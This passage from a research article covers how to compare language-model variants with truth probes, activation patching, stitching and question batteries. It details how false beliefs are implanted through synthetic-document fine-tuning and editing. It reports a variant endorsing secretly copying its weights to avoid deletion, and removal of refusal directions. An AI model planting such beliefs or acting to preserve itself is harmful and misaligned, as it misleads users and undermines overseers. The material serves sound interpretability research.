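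Du and colleagues ran all four on the pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B, training probes on five topics and testing them on the sixth. On statements about cities, the probe trained on the pretrained checkpoint classified the tuned model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for a probe trained on the tuned model. Across the six topics, the pretrained checkpoint's probe scored between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than the tuned model's probe. The two checkpoints' directions also had high cosine similarity.

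In the steering test, the models labeled statements TRUE or FALSE. Adding the pretrained checkpoint's truth direction made the tuned model label "The city of Paris is in China" TRUE with a probability of 0.94, the same as with its own direction. Du and colleagues measured the effect on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (full confidence in the opposite answer), and the effects of the two directions never differed by more than 0.04. Results on Mistral 7B were similar.

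Du and colleagues took the direction from layer 12 of the Llama models, which Poulis and colleagues found to be a transitional stage in the instruction-tuned checkpoint. At that layer, a direction that reverses on negated sentences and one that doesn't each explained about a third of the truth-related variance. All six of Du and colleagues' transfer topics consist of affirmative sentences, so some of what carried over may be a mixture of truth and wording. Repeating the transfer on negated sentences at a later layer would settle this.

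Probes do not transfer this well between every pair of language models. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) trained probes on the attention heads of Vicuna-7B and rotated them to fit the unrelated Mistral-7B as closely as possible. The rotated probes' scores for Mistral's heads correlated at only 0.31 with those from Mistral's own probes. The paper reports better transfer within a model family.

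The tests can disagree with one another, and each pattern suggests a different explanation.

| Frozen probe on the variant | Retrained probe | Angle | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | Accurate | Small | Both models encode truth along the same direction |
| Accurate | Accurate | Large | The direction rotated in ways that hardly affect the scores |
| Near chance | Accurate | Large | The variant encodes truth along a new direction, or the new probe found some other property |
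| Reversed | Accurate | Above 90° | Training flipped the encoding, or the old probe measures something that only used to match truth |
| Accurate | Near chance or reversed | Any | The new probe picked up a quirk of its training examples |
| Near chance | Near chance | Uninformative | The variant lost the information, or encodes it at another layer or in a form that linear probes miss |

Successful steering also shows that the variant's later layers respond to the direction. If the probes are accurate but steering fails, the information is readable, but the network may not use it, at least at that layer.

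Two variants in the top row can still disagree about some statements. The cake variant would probably belong there, because it would still separate ordinary truths from falsehoods and differ only on a handful of statements about ovens. A successful transfer shows that the same g works for both networks, as sharing a world model in the strict sense requires. The researcher then has to apply g to the disputed statements to see whether the variants agree on them.

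### A rotated direction with intact accuracy

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied this case for harmful requests rather than truth. Tsatsos took probes from four pretrained models and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUROC, 0.88 to 0.93 on the pretrained models, changed by at most 0.027 on the main test set and 0.053 on an independent one.

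If rotation were the only change and the two groups of prompts formed round clouds, a probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, or 87% for 30°. For the reasoning models, that share would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. A probe's score depends only on movement along its weight vector, so changes at right angles to that vector don't affect it. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". These rotated about as much as the harm direction in the reasoning models, so the rotation wasn't specific to harm.

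Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain why the ordinary angle can mislead. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, but the ordinary cosine counts every direction equally. Their alternative weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much the activations vary along each direction:

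weighted cosine = wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) · √(vᵀΣv))

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 0.01. The base model's probe has weights (1, 0) and the variant's has (1, 1). Their ordinary cosine is 0.71, but their weighted cosine is 1/√1.01, or 0.995, because the probes differ only on the feature that barely varies. Ying and colleagues compared probes for different kinds of truth within one model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe for one kind worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. They did not test the weighted cosine between variants, but the same reasoning applies if the researcher uses the variant's activations to compute Σ.

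How far fine-tuning rotates a model's truth direction is poor evidence of how much the model's beliefs changed. Sturgeon and colleagues contrast their role-play variants with the Llama variant trained on bad medical advice. The role-play variants' truth directions had a cosine of 0.97 with the base model's, while the bad-advice variant's had a cosine of 0.58. But the first figure comes from layer 30 and the second from layer 56, where the role-play variants averaged 0.82. A more thorough method of character training rotated the direction further than bad advice did, to a cosine of 0.40, but changed the scores of false claims less.

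A probe's AUROC can stay the same between variants while its false-positive rate at a fixed threshold rises. Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the pretrained models and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. The probes still ranked prompts about as well in the reasoning models, but the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. A truth probe with such a shift would classify more false statements as true in the variant, even if the variant's beliefs had not changed.

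### Calibrated lift

Calibrated lift corrects for such shifts. If a statement's raw score is s, and the model's average scores are F for false statements and T for true ones, then

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

The lift is the variant's calibrated score minus the base model's. Suppose the base model's averages are −4 for false statements and 6 for true ones, and "Cakes bake at 450°F" scores −3.5. The statement's calibrated score is (−3.5 + 4) / 10, or 0.05, which is close to the 0 that an average false statement gets. In the cake variant, the averages are −3 and 5 and the statement scores −0.6, so its calibrated score is (−0.6 + 3) / 8, or 0.30, and the lift is 0.25.

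The statement has moved a quarter of the way from a typical falsehood to a typical truth, but it is still closer to the falsehoods. The scale measures position along a direction, not probability, so this doesn't mean the variant is 30% confident in 450°F. If the matched falsehood "Cakes bake at 150°F" rises by 0.20, only 0.05 of the original statement's rise is specific to the claim in the training documents.

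The calibration statements should have the same format as the disputed ones and be about subjects that the fine-tuning did not address. If training has brought the true and false averages close together, T − F is small, and minor differences in the raw score produce large lifts. Researchers should therefore also report the raw averages.

### Frozen and retrained probes

A frozen probe measures activations along one fixed direction, so any change in its score must come from a change in the activations, but it can miss information that the variant now encodes along another direction. A retrained probe can find that information, but it may also learn a different property, so a difference in scores may reflect a change in the model, the probe, or both.

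*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how large the second problem can be. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite answer. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a truth probe trained only on those conversations could learn to track either one. With rivals the two are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the required answer will rank the rival conversations in reverse.

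This happened with a version of Gemma 2 9B that Jayabahu rewarded for deceiving rivals. The probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still encoded what was true, although the first score alone could suggest that the model had hidden or discarded it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing the two kinds.

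Jayabahu then ran Llama 3.1 8B under 14 system prompts without changing its weights. Probes retrained on the allies under each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rivals. One frozen probe, trained under another prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same conversations, although both classified held-out allies perfectly. A researcher with only the retrained probes could have concluded that the prompts changed how the model represents truth.

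Frozen probes can also fail when the model has to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on the original game and then frozen scored only 0.282 on one model, while retrained probes reached 1.000 in the deeper layers.

The same ambiguity could affect the Darwin variant. A probe retrained only on facts that a Victorian naturalist would have accepted and errors he would have rejected might learn to predict what the character would say rather than what is true, because the two coincide on those statements. The training set should therefore also include truths the character would deny and falsehoods he would affirm, labeled by their actual truth. The researcher should keep other statements of both kinds for the test.

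The frozen probe is the natural choice for comparing prompts on unchanged weights. After fine-tuning, the researcher needs both probes and has to state which model's averages set the scale. Suppose the variant's score of −0.6 in the example above came from the frozen probe. On the base model's scale, it would be (−0.6 + 4) / 10, or 0.34, and the lift would be 0.29 rather than 0.25.

The choice of probe can matter much more than that. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much character training raised truth scores for falsehoods the character would have believed, compared with other falsehoods. On Llama, the difference was 0.20 with retrained probes, 0.04 with the frozen probe on the base model's scale, and 0.39 with the frozen probe's direction but the variant's own averages. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the scale. For the variant trained on bad advice, retrained and frozen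 probes both found a clear increase for claims that deny historical atrocities (0.29 and 0.48), so that result depends less on the choice of probe.

### Copying activations between models

Activation patching tests what information a network can use, whereas probes show what a researcher can read from it. Du and colleagues first used patching within each model to find where that model stores facts.

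1. Run the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a false statement that differs only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, but replace the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one. Record how far this shifts the model's answer from FALSE toward TRUE.
4. Repeat step 3 for every token and layer to get a map of the places that matter.

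The subject, the object and the last token mattered in both the pretrained and the tuned model. The maps for the pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints of Llama 3.1 8B had correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. For a version fine-tuned only on example answers, the lowest correlation was 0.979. The Mistral models gave similar results, except on one dataset where a tuned model labelled most false statements TRUE.

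These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Du and colleagues rounded the maps into steps and set the lower half of the range to zero, so large areas match automatically, and individual cells still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also didn't compare unrelated models, whose maps might look similar because every such network has to combine the subject with the object. Most importantly, a map shows where a fact matters, not what the fact is. The cake variant could have the same map as its base model but store a different temperature in the same place.

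Patching between models tests the content more directly. Du and colleagues took activations from the pretrained model's run on the true statement and inserted them into the tuned model's run on the false one. This nearly always moved the tuned model's answer toward TRUE. Patching from the tuned model into the pretrained one often failed. Du and colleagues take these failures as evidence that post-training also develops new representations of knowledge, but the tuned model's activations could instead contain the same fact together with information about conversation or format that the pretrained model's later layers can't process.

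A researcher could apply the test to the cake variant by giving both models an unfinished sentence about baking a cake and copying the activation at "cake" from a middle layer of the variant into the base model. If the base model then continues with 450, the copied activation contains the new temperature, or something that leads to it, in a form the base model can use. Copying the last token's activation from the last layer would not test this, because that activation already determines the variant's next word. Repeating the test with the control variant, which was trained on the correct temperature, would show whether the copied activation merely makes the base model write about ovens.

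### Shared knowledge and different dispositions

Du and colleagues repeated their steering test with refusal. They found a refusal direction in each model by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activations should make a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The table gives the share of requests that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused.

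| | No intervention | Its own refusal direction | The pretrained model's direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless requests, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The pretrained model's direction had almost no effect. Du and colleagues rely on earlier work by Connor Kissane and colleagues for evidence that transfer succeeds the other way, from a tuned model to a pretrained one. The pretrained model's direction did have a large effect in the small Qwen 1.5 0.5B, where removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the chat model's own direction.

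Tsatsos tested the same pair of Llama checkpoints. A probe trained on the pretrained model to detect harmful requests worked slightly better on the instruction-tuned model than on the pretrained one. Post-training apparently preserved the information that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests but changed how that information leads to a refusal. The probes partly responded to alarming language, so the information that carried over may reflect alarming wording as much as actual harm.

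Two variants can share knowledge but use it differently. For example, a variant that refuses a question about explosives may represent the same facts about explosives as one that answers it.

A change in a model's disposition can also affect how well a truth probe detects lies. Ying and colleagues trained probes on true and false statements from several fields, then tested them on cases in which a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The AUROC was 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B pretrained Llama checkpoints, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat models. A probe that transfers well on plain facts may therefore still miss cases where a variant changes its answer to please the user.

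### Model stitching

Copying activations unchanged works only if both networks use the same coordinates. Model stitching relaxes this requirement by connecting the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small map, usually a linear transformation plus an offset. Training updates only the map. If the combined network performs well, the late layers can use what the early layers encode.

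The map can make two networks look more alike than they are. Suppose one image classifier recognises apples by their shape and another by their colour, and every round object in the training images is red. The map can learn to translate "round" into "red", and the stitched network will then classify the images correctly even though its two halves rely on different features. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) cites experiments by Smith and colleagues in which networks trained to use different visual cues could be stitched this way.

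As a remedy, Athanasiadis and colleagues pair each real photograph with an artificial image, which they make by adjusting random noise until the front network's activations nearly match those for the photograph. They train the map on the artificial images, with the back network's responses to them as the target, and test it on the photographs. If the back network responds differently to the two images in a pair, the stitched network will respond to the photograph as the back network did to the artificial image, and so the two networks will disagree on the test. The method was developed on small image classifiers and is still untested on language models.

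When comparing variants, it makes sense to try stitching without a map first. If that fails but a trained map succeeds, the variant may encode the same information in different coordinates. The researcher should train the map on unrelated facts and keep every statement about baking for the test. Otherwise the map could learn to turn 450 into 350, which would make the cake variant appear to match its base model.

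### Do the probes measure belief?

A probe can succeed by detecting any property that coincides with truth in its training statements. That property could be likelihood, since "Paris is in France" is a more probable sentence than "Paris is in China", or coherence, meaning how well a statement fits the text around it. This objection is serious for the cake variant because its training documents made "Cakes bake at 450°F" a familiar sentence, so a lift of 0.25 might reflect only familiarity. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

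Some evidence supports the coherence reading. Poulis and colleagues describe an experiment by Schouten and colleagues in which adding a premise before a statement could change how a probe classified it. Ying and colleagues placed true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Probes trained on ordinary facts then barely separated the true statements from the false ones, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A persona prompt also creates an expectation about what comes next, and that expectation alone could change the Darwin variant's scores.

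One reply is that a signal can help with prediction and still track truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified network in which a truth direction emerges because it helps prediction. When one statement in a text matches the associations the network has learned, the network predicts the correct ending of the next statement more confidently. The direction can arise there even if every training text is true, and it then separates true statements from false ones, which the network has never seen. If real models work similarly, a truth probe measures agreement with what the model has stored, which is close to what we need to compare world models. Probes in large models may still also pick up likelihood.

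Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the truth probe measures what a character would say. They trained a separate probe to distinguish falsehoods the character would have endorsed from those the character would have rejected. It was 95% accurate, but its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. Endorsement and truth were therefore separate in the activations, at least for these statements.

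Several controls can narrow the remaining doubt.

- Match the statements for likelihood. The researcher computes the probability that the variant assigns to each sentence and compares disputed and undisputed statements with similar values. If the lift disappears, likelihood is a sufficient explanation.
- Train another variant on documents that mention 450°F just as often but describe it as a myth. Familiarity should raise the score in both variants, while a change in what the model treats as true should raise it only in the original cake variant.
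- Compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the words. On test prompts that used the same alarming words in harmful and harmless requests, Tsatsos's word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.73, well below the probes. On the independent set, its 0.64 came within 0.03 of the weakest probe.
- Test whether the direction affects answers. Jayabahu's most accurate direction for reading the secret bit made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers truthful when added to the Gemma model's activations. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while a general truth direction slightly lowered performance.

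Du and colleagues' success at steering may not conflict with the last control, because their models had to answer TRUE or FALSE, and a direction could change the choice between those words without changing which fact the model uses. A harder test for the cake variant would put "Cakes bake at 350°F" in the prompt, add the truth direction to that sentence's activations, and ask the model to write code for a smart oven. If the temperature in the code changes from 450 to 350, and a random direction of the same length has no such effect, the truth direction influences more than the choice between TRUE and FALSE.

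## Testing beliefs through questions, challenges and consequences

A researcher can test how a variant uses a claim about oven temperature by asking it to write code for a smart oven and checking which temperature the code contains. Tests of this kind don't require access to the variant's activations.

Asking the cake variant whether cakes bake at 450°F is a simpler test, but it is the weakest one. The variant might agree because it memorised a sentence, is playing a character or tends to go along with the user. Slocum and colleagues showed that direct answers also reveal little about how widely a model applies a claim. They trained models on 40,000 texts about a false claim and varied how many different prompts they used to generate the texts. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of a single description. Greater variety barely changed the answers to direct questions, but it made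 the models much more likely to use the claim when a question involved it only indirectly.

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth by three criteria. The model uses a deep belief in related tasks and reasoning (generality), maintains it under its own scrutiny and objections from others (robustness), and represents it internally as it represents ordinary true statements. Questions can test generality and robustness, but testing the third criterion requires truth probes or similar tools.

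### The battery of questions

| Test | Example for the cake variant | Explanation it helps rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | "What should I set the oven to for a sponge?" | A memorised sentence |
| Negation | "Is 450°F too hot for a cake?" | A habit of answering yes |
| Consequence | Which burn precautions does a commercial bakery need? | A claim with no links to other knowledge |
| Estimate | What does a bakery spend each year on oven maintenance? | A claim that the model doesn't use in calculations |
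| Task | Write code for a smart oven | A claim that affects only what the model says about cakes |
| Challenge | "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." | An answer that the model drops at the first objection |
| Debate | Another model spends four turns pointing out contradictions | A claim that survives only because nobody has argued against it |
| Critique | "Another model wrote this recipe. What is false in it?" | Knowledge of the truth that ordinary questions don't bring out |
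| Leaving the role | "Stop playing any character and answer from first principles." | A role |

The questions about consequences, estimates and tasks must not mention 450°F, or the variant could accept the premise from the question. The best evidence is a detail that the question could not have supplied. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the false claim that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. Many real traders use those ratios, so a trading program that includes them is weak evidence of the false belief. But the model also cited 2018 research by Dr. Elena Marconi, a fictional researcher who appears only in the training documents.

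Estimates are hard to interpret from the final number alone. Slocum and colleagues asked three versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of programmes that combine psychology and quantitative finance. The fine-tuned version estimated $66 million. A version given the Fibonacci claim in its prompt mentioned the theory but estimated $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from a version that ignored the claim. For the cake variant, the researcher should check which oven temperature the calculation assumes and repeat the question many times.

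The researcher can wait for the variant to state a claim and then object to it or, as Sturgeon and colleagues did, write the claim into the variant's side of the conversation before objecting. Prefilling the claim lets the researcher challenge every variant on the same statements, including ones that a given variant would never have made unprompted.

In the last test in the table, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and instructed it to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The instruction reveals which answer the researcher expects, so a compliant model might retract a claim it otherwise relies on. Researchers could measure how much of the retraction is compliance by giving the same instruction to a variant that learned a true claim from similar documents.

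### Three ways to implant a false claim

Slocum and colleagues used most of these tests to compare three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B Instruct a false belief. They chose 24 claims in four classes.

| Class | Claims | Example | What the model knew beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
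| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge that conflicts with the claim |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic facts that conflict with the claim |

The cake claim is in the egregious class. In its full version, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

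For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the team kept the most effective one for each claim. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, an algorithm that changes one of the network's matrices so that the representation of a subject leads to a new object. For example, an edit might change the object for "the optimal temperature for cake baking" from 350°F to 450°F. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should leave other facts unchanged.

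The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, has four steps.

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting evidence and likely consequences.
2. Have a language model invent types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then write and revise many documents that presuppose the description.
3. Put a short tag before each document, exclude the tag from the training loss, and mix in ordinary web pages. Without this step, the variant tends to bring up ovens in unrelated conversations.
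4. Fine-tune the model to predict the text. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each claim, and trained a LoRA adapter.

Direct editing did poorly throughout. It often changed one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent set of beliefs around it. The algorithm works best on short statements with a compact subject and object, so the team had to split each story into many such statements.

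Prompting and fine-tuning on synthetic documents both made the model use the false claims in tasks, estimates and reasoning about consequences, although less reliably when the claims were egregious. But when Slocum and colleagues told the models to answer according to what they actually believed, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment, while the fine-tuned model answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In debates, prompted models often gave up their claims, while fine-tuned models often defended theirs with details from the training documents.

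Longer reasoning made little difference. When a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had up to about 1,200 tokens to question its own knowledge, it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it described 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F.

### Why prompted claims collapse

A claim in a system prompt changes the model's input but not its weights. A request for oven code gives the model no reason to ignore the claim, so the claim affects the answer. When an instruction casts doubt on what the model has read, the model can still use the knowledge in its weights instead.

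A newer experiment supports this explanation. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B and recorded whether the model named the prompt as its source. In one test with 80 facts, the unmodified model acted on the false fact in 30% of answers but did so without citing the prompt in only 8% of answers, so it was mostly reporting what was in the prompt.

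Sutradhar and Roger then tried to make prompted facts work like learned ones. They fine-tuned a single model on documents about thousands of false facts and put the relevant fact in the prompt before each document. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after 10,000. Under repeated objections, however, the model still gave up its claims more often than variants fine-tuned on one fact each. After similar training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt.

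### Why implanted claims about basic science stay brittle

Training on synthetic documents changes a model's weights without necessarily erasing what it learned before. The model that learned the inverse cube law of gravity could use it in physics problems and still identify it as false when asked for a critique, probably because both this law and the correct one remained available and the form of the question determined which one the model used. Pretraining data contain far more material that depends on the correct law of gravity than material about how Roman concrete repairs itself.

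Slocum and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Before training, they recorded how much probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims in how well the implant succeeded. They also began every training document with a warning that its contents were false. The warning weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones.

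The team taught 20 false claims and 20 true ones to Llama 3.1 8B to see whether implanted claims differ internally from genuine knowledge. They trained a probe to separate the false claims from true statements and tested it on topics outside its training set. The probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

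A model can represent a claim differently for reasons other than disbelief. The probe's direction partly matched sparse-autoencoder latents for hypothetical scenarios, which fits disbelief, but it also matched latents for what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected that style. Implanting true claims in the same way controls for some of these differences, though documents about false claims may still contain more expressions of surprise.

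### Belief or a sustained pretence

A model could pass many of these tests by pretending to believe a claim. As a comparison, Slocum and colleagues instructed the original model to pretend that each false claim was true. It did well on direct questions and multiple choice but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then wrote scenarios in which the false answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff, the model told to pretend abandoned the falsehood much more often than the fine-tuned one.

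*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing the belief. Using harmful claims helps a little, because models sometimes refuse to role-play beliefs they consider harmful. A role-playing model is therefore a useful baseline, but a variant that defends the claim for longer than the baseline could still be role-playing more persistently.

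### A consistency table for two variants

The battery produces a list of answers for each variant. A variant often gives different answers when asked the same question twice, so a researcher comparing two lists has to allow for this inconsistency.

Suppose each variant answers each question ten times, and the researcher sorts the answers into categories, such as "uses 350°F", "uses 450°F" and "unclear". The agreement between variants A and B is the chance that a random answer from A falls in the same category as a random answer from B. The self-agreement of a variant is the chance that two different answers of its own match. The adjusted difference is then

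D = ½ (self-agreement of A + self-agreement of B) − agreement between A and B

D is about 0 when the variants give the same mixture of answers, however much those answers vary. It is 1 when each variant always gives a single answer and the two variants' answers differ. The numbers in this table are invented, and every answer uses either 350°F or 450°F.

| Test | Base model, answers using 450°F | Cake variant, answers using 450°F | Agreement between them | Average self-agreement | D |
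| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oven code | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Maintenance estimate | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Critique of a recipe | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

For the oven code, the cake variant's ten answers form 45 pairs. The eight answers with 450°F make 28 matching pairs and the two with 350°F make one, so its self-agreement is 29/45, or 0.64. The base model's self-agreement is 1, so the average of the two is 0.82.

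The two models agree on the maintenance estimate only half the time, but on average each agrees with itself no more often than that, so the low agreement isn't evidence that their beliefs differ. In the critique, both models nearly always recognise 450°F as wrong. A variant with the results in this table would use the claim in answers and code but reject it on inspection, like the model that learned the inverse cube law.

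A real table needs many questions in each row, because ten answers to one question may all reflect the same quirk of wording. To estimate the uncertainty in the average D, the researcher can resample whole questions and recalculate it. The table also needs columns for the usual controls, such as a cake variant with another random seed and a variant trained on documents about 350°F.

Keeping rows for different frames separate is safer than averaging them. A Darwin variant might differ from its base model under a persona prompt but match it after an instruction to leave the role, and an average would hide that pattern.

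Self-agreement doesn't capture every kind of inconsistency, because a variant can give the same answer to one question ten times and contradict it when answering a related question. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) isolates this problem with multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so that a failure of reasoning doesn't count as a change of belief. Size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but it also increased logical failures. A variant trained on code could therefore give more consistent answers than its base model without holding different beliefs about the world.

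### When a belief affects only some conduct

In 2026, a researcher tested whether a belief that scores well on the battery also changes the model's behavior more broadly. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 6,903 synthetic documents about a fictional 2027 report, in which a research consortium concluded that certain advanced "long-horizon" language models count as moral persons. The fine-tuned variant did well on most tests of belief depth, and so did the original model with the report in its prompt.

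The researcher then asked 50 questions about an AI system that had taken money from its user as payment for degrading work. The variant sided with the AI system in 38% of its answers, the prompted model did so more often, and the original model almost never did.

Longer conversations gave mixed results. An automated auditor tested the variant in seven scenarios, holding five conversations of up to 30 turns in each. In interviews about the welfare of AI systems, the variant argued for the consortium's conclusions and applied them to itself, although the documents concerned other models. In one conversation, it endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, involving matters such as shutdown orders and unauthorised payments, it behaved much like the original model. In the remaining scenario, it often made up tool results, so its poor scores there had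 little to do with the belief.

The questions about belief often contained cues from the documents, such as "long-horizon", but the workplace scenarios mostly didn't. The variant may have needed a cue to retrieve the claim, or it may have learned a story about a consortium without connecting it to its own decisions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had so few conversations and no prompted model in the audits. It does show that a high score on questions about a claim doesn't predict behavior in settings that don't mention the claim.

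Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, repeatedly found the same problem at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Their models recalled implanted facts when asked but often didn't use them in tasks. Results improved when the documents resembled the task. For example, a general document about European regulators' preference for cautious programming might not affect how a model rewrites a TypeScript program, while a document about TypeScript and European rules might. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that political views from training conversations weakened as questions moved further from the original topics, but still affected a task that measured gender bias.

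The form of a claim also matters. Sutradhar and Roger's model used new facts without citing the prompt 77% of the time when each fact was a single sentence, but about 40% of the time when they rewrote the facts as news articles or policy documents.

Training a model on a false claim can also affect how it handles unrelated claims. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and places invented for the test. Variants trained on documents about one false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training also made true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe. The battery for the cake variant therefore needs questions unrelated to baking. If the variant has become more credulous in general, its answers about 450°F are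 weaker evidence of a specific belief.

### Misleading answers and their controls

Researchers usually have another language model, the judge, classify the answers, and its instructions can shift the results. For questions about consequences, Slocum and colleagues told the judge which description of the world was false and had it count any answer with no false details as agreeing with the truth. For tasks, they had the judge label such answers ambiguous and then excluded them. A vague answer would therefore lower the measured belief rate in the first test but not affect it in the second.

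Leaving out unclear answers can change a rate a lot. If 8 answers out of 100 use 450°F, 2 use 350°F and 90 are unclear, the 450°F rate is 80% without the unclear answers and 8% with them. Sutradhar and Roger divided by all the questions and, for their main tests, didn't tell the judge which world was real. Their judge still made mistakes. It accepted one answer as not citing the prompt even though the answer's reasoning contained the phrase "as per the given account".

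As a control, researchers can hide the variant's identity and the true answer from the judge, and have it classify each answer twice with the two descriptions in opposite orders. People should check a sample of the judge's classifications, including answers whose correct classification they already know. A simple program can read the temperature from oven code without a judge.

**Stubbornness can be mistaken for belief.** A variant may defend the implanted claim, 450°F, because training made it defend everything. To test for this, the researcher should write each claim, 450°F or a matched falsehood such as 150°F, into the variant's side of the conversation and then challenge it in the same words. If the variant defends 450°F in 80% of conversations and 150°F in 75%, only five percentage points are specific to the implanted claim. The judge should classify the variant's conclusion and ignore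 its tone. In the debate about Kansas, the fine-tuned model praised its opponent's analysis in several replies but never withdrew the claim.

A variant that gives up the 450°F claim when challenged may be deferring to a confident source, as it would on any topic, rather than showing that it never believed the claim. Slocum and colleagues gave fine-tuned models fictional search results that stated the truth, and belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. They also gave the unmodified model search results that supported the false claims. For most classes of claim, it accepted the falsehoods about as readily as the fine-tuned models had accepted the truth, even though it had previously known the truth. To control for deference, a test can apply equal pressure toward true and false claims and include facts that both variants certainly know. If a variant also gives up Paris as the capital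 of France, its abandoning 450°F is weak evidence of what it believed.

Højmark and Scheurer put prompts from their evaluation at the start of the training documents. This improved recall more than anything else they tried, though it made some models worse at ordinary conversation. The method suited their goal of making models use a fact in a particular test. In a comparison of variants, the same method would make a claim look more general than it is.

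Training against the judge causes a related problem. In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for using the prompted fact without naming its source. Scores rose on tests not used in training, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt. They therefore also decoded the model's activations into words, which the reward didn't cover, and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". In the rewarded model, these terms were about as rare for false facts in the prompt as for true ones.

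The best protection is to keep some kinds of task out of training. If the cake variant learned from documents and conversations in English, the researcher can test it with code that controls an oven, or with questions in another language. Slocum and colleagues translated their direct questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and the fine-tuned models endorsed the false claims as often as in English. The researcher could also train a variant on the same evaluation prompts but with documents about 350°F, to measure how much of the cake variant's score comes from the format.

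## Measuring whether variants make the same mistakes

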